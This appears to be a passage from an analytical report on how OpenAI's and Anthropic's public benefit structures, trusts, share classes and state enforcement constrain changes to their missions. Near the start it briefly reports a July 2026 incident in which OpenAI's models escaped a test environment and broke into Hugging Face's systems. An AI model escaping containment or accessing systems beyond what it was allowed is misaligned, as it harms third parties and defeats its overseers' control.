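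State intervention at the level of a company's charter "does not happen often", The Philadelphia Inquirer reported, and the public cannot force an attorney general to sue. An attorney general's office that occasionally reviews a hospital merger or the sale of a museum's assets may also struggle to judge whether a software company tested a model carefully enough.

The first serious test came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That September, Not For Private Gain reviewed OpenAI's compliance and called the company "potentially noncompliant" with the rule that directors consider only the mission when deciding safety matters. It based this on the Hugging Face incident and others over the past year. It had no evidence of what the directors had discussed and could not tell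 whether the safety committee had known about earlier failures. California's attorney general has opened an investigation, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*.

The investigation shows a practical difference between OpenAI and an ordinary PBC, though it is not a finding that OpenAI broke its promises. If another developer's models had caused the same damage, the state might have investigated under other laws, but only stockholders could have sued over the directors' failure to weigh the public benefit.

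The same review found no amendments to the PBC's charter since the restructuring, and no sign that the company had taken any step that required the Foundation's approval without getting it. The structure has therefore lasted its first year, but nobody has yet tried to change the purpose over opposition.

### What the verdict against Musk decided

Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, tried to enforce OpenAI's original purpose by suing to remove its chief executive, Sam Altman, and undo its conversion to a for-profit business. Tabios (2026) valued the case at $150 billion in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. In May 2026 a federal jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case, as O'Brien reported.

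The verdict was about timing, so the jury did not have to decide whether the restructuring was faithful to the nonprofit's mission, and OpenAI cannot cite the result as proof that it was. A win for Musk could have undone the structure entirely, but his loss left it in place, with the attorneys general as its main outside enforcers.

The verdict does not limit what those officials can do. They were not relying on Musk's rights as a donor, and the California agreement states that it does not settle anyone's rights in other litigation. The finding that Musk sued too late also does not obviously apply to new conduct, such as a release the safety committee should have stopped, which is likely to be the subject of future disputes.

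The trial did produce useful evidence besides Kolter's account of the delayed models. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the PBC "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain reads this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders see the Foundation mainly as a philanthropy. That may read too much into an answer about whether the nonprofit employed safety researchers. But the group found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, and part-time directors would find it hard to do that work alone.

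### The planned stock-market listing

OpenAI announced on June 8, 2026 that it had confidentially filed for a public offering. It said it had not decided on timing and that some of its plans were probably easier to carry out as a private company. In November, its president, Greg Brockman, said the company expected to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, 2026). By December, it was aiming for the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026).

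The public cannot learn from a confidential filing what rights the new investors will get. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the safety committee's contract will survive the offering. Nothing in the California agreement ends them when OpenAI lists its shares. OpenAI would need the Foundation's consent to let public investors elect some of the directors. It would also have to notify the states, because the Foundation would lose its sole right to appoint the board.

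Selling new shares could also gradually weaken the Foundation without any such change. With 26% of the votes, it can block the removal of a director unless holders of about 90% of the other stock vote for removal. If its stake fell to 15%, about 78% would be enough, though the Foundation would still appoint the replacement.

Fried expects investors to push for more than this. He told Gioino "it wouldn't surprise me" if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the October 2025 agreement should its structure prevent it from going public at a reasonable valuation. He added that Altman seems quite effective at getting what he wants. He also thinks the Foundation's directors are no more constrained than the ones who fired Altman in 2023.

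The prediction is plausible because asking would be easy for OpenAI, and the attorneys general have been willing to negotiate before. But in that negotiation they kept the nonprofit in control after OpenAI had planned to end its control, so a request might not succeed. A request would also draw attention to the company's safety record while California was investigating it.

According to EconoTimes, OpenAI cut its latest funding target from $30 billion to no more than $20 billion, and its target valuation from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, after investors showed less interest than it had expected. Investors evidently still value the company at more than a trillion dollars, and they may be worried about its losses or its competitors rather than the Foundation.

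## Anthropic as a public benefit corporation

Anthropic's seven co-founders control 50.1% of the general stockholder vote, just enough to approve removing the company's benefit purpose under Delaware's default rule. But the board has to propose the change first, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) elects four of the seven directors. Before Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, a large enough majority of stockholders could apparently overrule the trust. Since then, the founders and employees together can reportedly overrule it. The size of the vote they need is unconfirmed, as is whether the charter now requires more than a majority to change the purpose.

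### The 2023 design

Three lawyers who helped Anthropic draft the original design, Morley, Berger and Simmerman, give the fullest account of it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The founders thought AI might soon become immensely powerful, and that laws and norms did not yet constrain the companies building it. They also thought Anthropic could lead on safety only if it led commercially. Anthropic was already a PBC, and in 2023 it added a trust to choose some of its directors.

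The trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, which at first let it elect one of the five directors. That number would rise to two and then three as time passed or the company raised more money. The charter also entitled the trustees to advance notice of certain major decisions. The charter in force in October 2026 described some of these decisions more specifically, such as transferring a sufficiently capable AI model to someone else.

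The LTBT is a "purpose trust", meaning its trustees work towards a stated aim rather than for named beneficiaries. The aim matches the company's own. Its five voting trustees serve one-year terms. Anthropic chose the first ones, and the trustees now choose their successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. The trustees can ask the company for information, but it may refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' confidential data.

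Morley and colleagues describe three ways to change the trust's rights:

- The trustees and the stockholders agree to the change.
- The trustees and the company's directors agree to it. This was possible only until the trust gained the power to elect most of the board.
- A supermajority of stockholders approves it, without the trustees.

The lawyers call the last of these a "failsafe" for stockholders against the trustees. Fried and Reiter defend this investor removal power as a limit on the damage that guardians can do. The required supermajority would grow over time, because the company would need a firmer commitment as its technology became more powerful.

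### What outsiders knew before the offering

The lawyers did not give the size of the supermajority, and Anthropic did not publish the trust agreement. Shortly before the offering, a Wall Street Journal article, published in German by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), still described the trust as opaque and its terms as undisclosed.

Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* gives a threshold of 75% of the voting power from September 2023 to November 2025. An automated check of that entry found that this was only one of two routes, and that the other required majorities of the founders' stock and the preferred stock. The 75% excluded Class T and non-voting preferred shares. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported a figure of 85% of votes. An increase from 75% to 85% would fit the lawyers' description of a threshold that grows, but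 neither figure comes from a publicly available trust agreement.

In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong contributor, read the charter Anthropic had adopted a few weeks earlier and found no clause that let other stockholders override the trust. One clause allowed the company to convert Class T into ordinary common stock, but only with the consent of the trust and of supermajorities of several other classes.

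This seems to conflict with the lawyers' account, in which the charter, the trust agreement and the related contracts all used the same amendment procedures. Either Anthropic had changed the charter since 2023, or another document gave the stockholders their power. The second explanation seemed more likely to loops, who presumed that the trust agreement let some large majority of stockholders dissolve the trust.

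There was also an unpublished voting agreement, which the trust appeared to be a party to and which might have required it to choose directors in a particular way. Anyone who relied on the charter alone could therefore have been wrong about who could remove the trust and how freely it could act. loops argued that a company whose purpose is to benefit humanity should publish both agreements.

### The share classes since November 2026

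Anthropic rewrote its share structure for the offering. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the founders had never had extra voting power and that the new stock would help insulate them from outside shareholders.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | General matters, with 49.9% of the total vote | Yes |
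| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The LTBT (one share) | Election and removal of four of the seven directors | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | General matters, with 50.1% of the total vote | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The general vote elects the three directors whom the trust does not choose. The founders' Class F shares carry a fixed 50.1% of that vote, so the founders can fill all three seats. Between them, the trust and the founders elect the entire board (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Anthropic can sell any number of new Class A shares without reducing Class F's 50.1%.

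Class A holders can vote, but Anthropic warned them in its registration statement that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter", according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

The largest outside investors have even less formal say. After the offering and a $26 billion private sale of stock, Amazon owned 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Both holdings are Class N, so Amazon and Google cannot vote on whether to keep or remove the public benefit purpose. The shares that seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought in the private sale are also Class N, as is the roughly 5% of the company that Anthropic put into its own Public Benefit Fund. A Class N share generally becomes a Class A share when its holder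 sells it to an unaffiliated buyer, so some of these shares could later carry votes under new owners.

#### How the founders' share works

The founders vote their Class F share as a group. If a majority of them cannot agree, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A vote. Suppose six founders remain and split three to three on a proposal, while Class A holders vote 60% in favour and 40% against. The Class F votes are then also split 60% to 40%, so the public investors in effect decide the outcome.

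Class F ends once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. Before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) carried a report that the arrangement copied one at the software company Palantir and would require each of the three founders to keep a minimum number of shares.

That minimum seems low. Lichtenberg writes that each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares and can keep a say in the Class F vote after giving away 98% of them. That would leave a founder with about 4.8 million shares. Three such founders would together own less than 0.1% of Anthropic but still control 50.1% of the general vote, and any two of them could decide how to cast it.

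This makes sense for founders who have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, since they can donate the stock without losing control. It also means their power over the company's purpose does not depend on a large financial stake.

#### How the trust works now

The trust's right to elect most of the board has no expiry date. According to Zinner, the trustees appoint new trustees by majority vote, after notifying the board's Nominating and Governance Committee. They can renew their own one-year terms without limit. One of the four board seats they fill requires additional approval, but it is unconfirmed whose. If the approval must come from the founders or from directors the founders elect, the trust can freely choose only three of the seven directors, which is not a majority.

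Under Nasdaq's rules, the trust's control of the board exempts Anthropic from having an independent nominating committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, notes that the company used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. Because the committee learns in advance whom the trustees plan to appoint, Amodei, a founder, gets advance notice of who will supervise the founders, though this falls well short of a veto.

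### Who can override the trust

There are three competing descriptions of who can overrule the trust: a supermajority of investors, holders of 85% of the votes, and the founders together with employees. The first two apply to the period before the offering and are probably the same power, with only the second giving the threshold. The third applies to the structure that replaced the earlier one.

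Mowshowitz (2026) read the full registration statement and concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders "with the employees" can overrule the LTBT. This is consistent with the cover of the filing, which describes Class E as a class for employees that votes only on limited matters, and with the September report in Business Standard, which described it as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues.

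| Period | Who could overrule the trust | How well established |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to November 2025 | Stockholders with 75% of certain votes, or by a second route through founder and preferred-stock majorities | The lawyers confirm that a supermajority could do it. The figure is from a secondary source |
| November 2025 to the offering | Stockholders with a reported 85% of votes | The charter had no such clause, so the power was presumably in the trust agreement |
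| Since the offering | The founders and employees together | One reader's summary of the filing, consistent with what its cover states about Class E |

The proportion of employees who must agree is unconfirmed. It is also unclear whether "overrule" means ending the trust, changing its rights or only reversing a particular decision, and whether investors kept any override of their own.

The founders hold 50.1% of the general vote, so outside investors cannot reach 75% or 85% of it without them. If the old threshold survived and includes Class F, reaching 85% takes the founders plus about 70% of the Class A votes. Investors could act alone only if the count excludes Class F, as the earlier count excluded Class T. Otherwise, the failsafe that the lawyers designed for stockholders in 2023 is either gone or subject to a founder veto.

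### Does the charter add hurdles to changing the purpose?

Class F has enough votes on its own to meet the default majority rule, so the founders could approve removing the public benefit purpose even if every Class A holder voted against it. Their majority is thin, but it does not depend on how many other stockholders vote.

A stricter charter rule would change this. The table shows how much of the Class A vote the founders would need in addition to their own votes.

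| Votes required to change the purpose | Class A votes needed in addition to Class F |
|---|---|
| Majority (the default) | None |
| Two-thirds | 33% |
| 75% | 50% |
| 85% | 70% |

The founders own about 1.7 billion Class A shares, so they would already have some of those Class A votes. Since 846.8 million shares make up about 5% of the company, the founders' shares are roughly a tenth of all its stock. Amazon, Google and the Public Benefit Fund hold about a third of the stock in Class N, so the founders have perhaps 15% of Class A and about 57% of the general vote in total. To reach two-thirds, they would need a little over a fifth of the remaining Class A votes. Their share of the Class A vote will shrink as they give shares away.

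Anthropic's charter may set a stricter rule than the default vote for changing the company's purpose, but this is unconfirmed. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that changing the governance structure requires substantial agreement among several parties. According to Popular AI, Class E votes on "specified protections", which could include the purpose. But a charter can protect other terms and leave the purpose clause to the default vote, as most listed PBCs in Dammann's study did.

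Ending the trust would not by itself end Anthropic's public benefit purpose, so a group that wanted to remove both would need to take two steps. KSL reports that the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions even if someone with no commitment to the mission acquired the Class T stock.

### Three attempts to remove the purpose

In each of these scenarios, someone wants to delete the benefit purpose and turn Anthropic into a conventional corporation.

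#### The founders want it and the trust's directors refuse

If the founders decided that PBC status was holding the company back, the three directors they elect could propose an amendment. If the four directors the trust elects voted against it, the proposal would fail and never reach the stockholders. The founders could not use their 50.1% to get around the board, because stockholders cannot start an amendment.

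At most companies, a majority stockholder could then replace the directors who voted no. At Anthropic, only the trust can remove its directors without cause, and a disagreement about the purpose would hardly count as cause.

The trust needs to keep its seats full. In October 2026 one of its four seats was empty because a director had resigned in May and the trust had not yet chosen a successor. Under the charter then in force, according to loops, the chief executive could break a tied board vote if he was also a director and had no conflict of interest. If the other six directors had split evenly on an amendment, Dario Amodei, the chief executive and one of the founders, would have had the deciding vote. If that rule survived the offering, the trust could lose its veto when a seat was empty or a director was absent.

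The founders' other option is to override the trust with the employees' support. If the override requires a charter amendment, the board has to propose it, and the trust's directors can refuse. The Class T share would also get a separate class vote under § 242(b)(2), because the amendment would take away its special right to elect directors. So the override works against an unwilling trust only if the charter or trust agreement already lets the founders and employees trigger it themselves.

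If there is such a mechanism, the employees decide the outcome. The founders could overrule or end the trust, elect a cooperative board, have it propose the amendment, and approve the amendment with Class F. Many employees may have joined because of the mission and would refuse. But most presumably own stock too, and they work for the people asking for their votes. It is hard to guess how they would vote if the founders told them the company could not compete as a PBC.

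#### The founders and the trust's directors agree

If all seven directors support the change, the board can propose it immediately. Anthropic then has to notify its stockholders and explain the proposal publicly, as Allbirds did. At the meeting, Class F's votes pass the amendment under the default rule. The company then files its certificate of amendment, removing the public benefit purpose within a couple of months.

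Trustees who disagree with the four directors they chose cannot vote on the amendment, because Class T stock carries votes only on directors. They can replace those directors, however, and if the old right to notice covers a change of purpose, they will learn of the plan in time to do so. The OpenAI Foundation can refuse its consent, but Anthropic's trustees would have to act through the board before the filing. An explicit right to approve any change of purpose would let the trust block one directly, but it is unconfirmed whether the charter includes that right.

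If the trustees also agree, few people could still object. The Class A holders would lose the vote, and employees could stop the amendment only if it falls within the limited matters Class E votes on. A Class A holder with $2 million of stock could sue, but would probably lose if the directors had no conflict of interest and had considered the public benefit. Unlike OpenAI's directors, Anthropic's would not have to wait while two attorneys general studied the plan. Morley and colleagues say the company and certain groups of long-term stockholders can enforce the trust, but in this scenario the company wants the change.

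A supermajority clause would help the public investors. With a two-thirds requirement, they could block the amendment if nearly four-fifths of the Class A shares that the founders do not own voted no or did not vote. The clause would also have to cover mergers and conversions, or the board could use one of those to avoid the supermajority vote.

#### Class F has lapsed and outside investors want it

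Suppose that in 2045 only two founders remain in the founders' company. Class F ends after 90 days, and Class A holders then have the entire general vote. An investment fund persuades most of them that Anthropic should become a conventional corporation.

The investors now have enough votes to approve an amendment but still need the board to propose one. KSL reports that once Class F is gone, the board will divide into three groups, with one group elected each year for a three-year term. If the three directors whom the investors can elect are in different groups, replacing them all takes three annual meetings. Even then, the trust has four seats to the investors' three, and its directors can refuse to propose an amendment for as long as the trust exists.

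Anthropic's purpose is probably safest in this scenario. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company once enough founders have left. The biggest uncertainty is whether investors would regain a way to override the trust when Class F ends. If the old supermajority rule returns then, an 85% threshold would be very hard to reach at a widely held company. If no such rule exists, the trust would answer only to its own members and whoever can enforce the trust agreement in court.

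In theory, a buyer with 90% of the Class A stock could absorb the company in a merger without the board's approval. The trust's Class T stock would not stop this if it votes only on directors. Anthropic is worth well over a trillion dollars, so this is a remote possibility today, but its share price could fall a long way in twenty years. The charter could let the trust block such a merger by giving Class T a vote on mergers.

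### The company's case for the structure

Anthropic defends the founders' votes as protection for its mission. According to KSL, it told investors that the founders were "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The trust is a second layer of protection, which Anthropic describes in the registration statement as an independent body of trustees who have no financial interest in the company and help ensure that it balances its goals responsibly. The rules for what happens when Class F or Class T goes away are meant to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change".

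The argument applies most strongly to outside investors, who are the most likely to want the purpose removed if it becomes expensive. At an ordinary listed PBC, a hostile fund could win over the holders of a majority of the stock and replace the board. At Anthropic, it cannot win any board seats while the founders are united, and it can win at most three after they leave. Among insiders, the trust cannot remove the purpose alone, and the founders can do so without the trust only if they win the employees' support.

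The founders' pledge to donate 80% of their wealth supports the argument a little, because they would personally gain less from a higher share price than most controlling stockholders would. They may still want a higher price, though, so that they have more to give.

### The case against

Critics object that the structure takes power from investors and gives it to the founders without giving any to the public. They are right that investors lost power to the founders in the general vote. Before the offering, according to loops, the common stockholders elected two directors and the preferred stockholders elected one. The founders now control all three seats, and the trust's four seats did not change.

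If Mowshowitz is right, a more serious shift is in who can override the trust. In 2023 investors could remove it, so the trustees had reason to avoid harming investors. Now the founders can remove it with the help of their staff. Two of the founders are the chief executive and the president, whom the trust's directors are supposed to supervise, and supervision is weaker when executives can help dismiss their supervisors. Fried and Reiter's argument for a kill switch does not justify giving this power to the founders, because they wanted investors to have it.

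Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the choice of five trustees was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thought the founders' part in choosing the first trustees might help preserve the mission, or might raise questions about the trustees' independence.

Another concern is the trustees' expertise. Anthropic lists AI safety first among the fields that the trust should cover. The four trustees at the time of the filing were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Such trustees may be able to recognise an attempt to delete the benefit purpose, but they would have more trouble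 judging whether the company was neglecting it, for instance by releasing a model too early.

According to Popular AI, the filing gives the trust no authority over daily management or strategy, so the trust can influence a release only by choosing directors and giving advice. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement that the board decide whether to release a dangerous model. The company could therefore keep its purpose, its trust and its PBC status and still make the decisions that critics fear most.

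Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test will come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". Users and the wider public have the most at stake in that test, but they have no vote and are not beneficiaries of the trust. They can sue over the balancing requirement only if they buy enough stock, and a suit would achieve little if the founders and the trust had both decided to drop the purpose.
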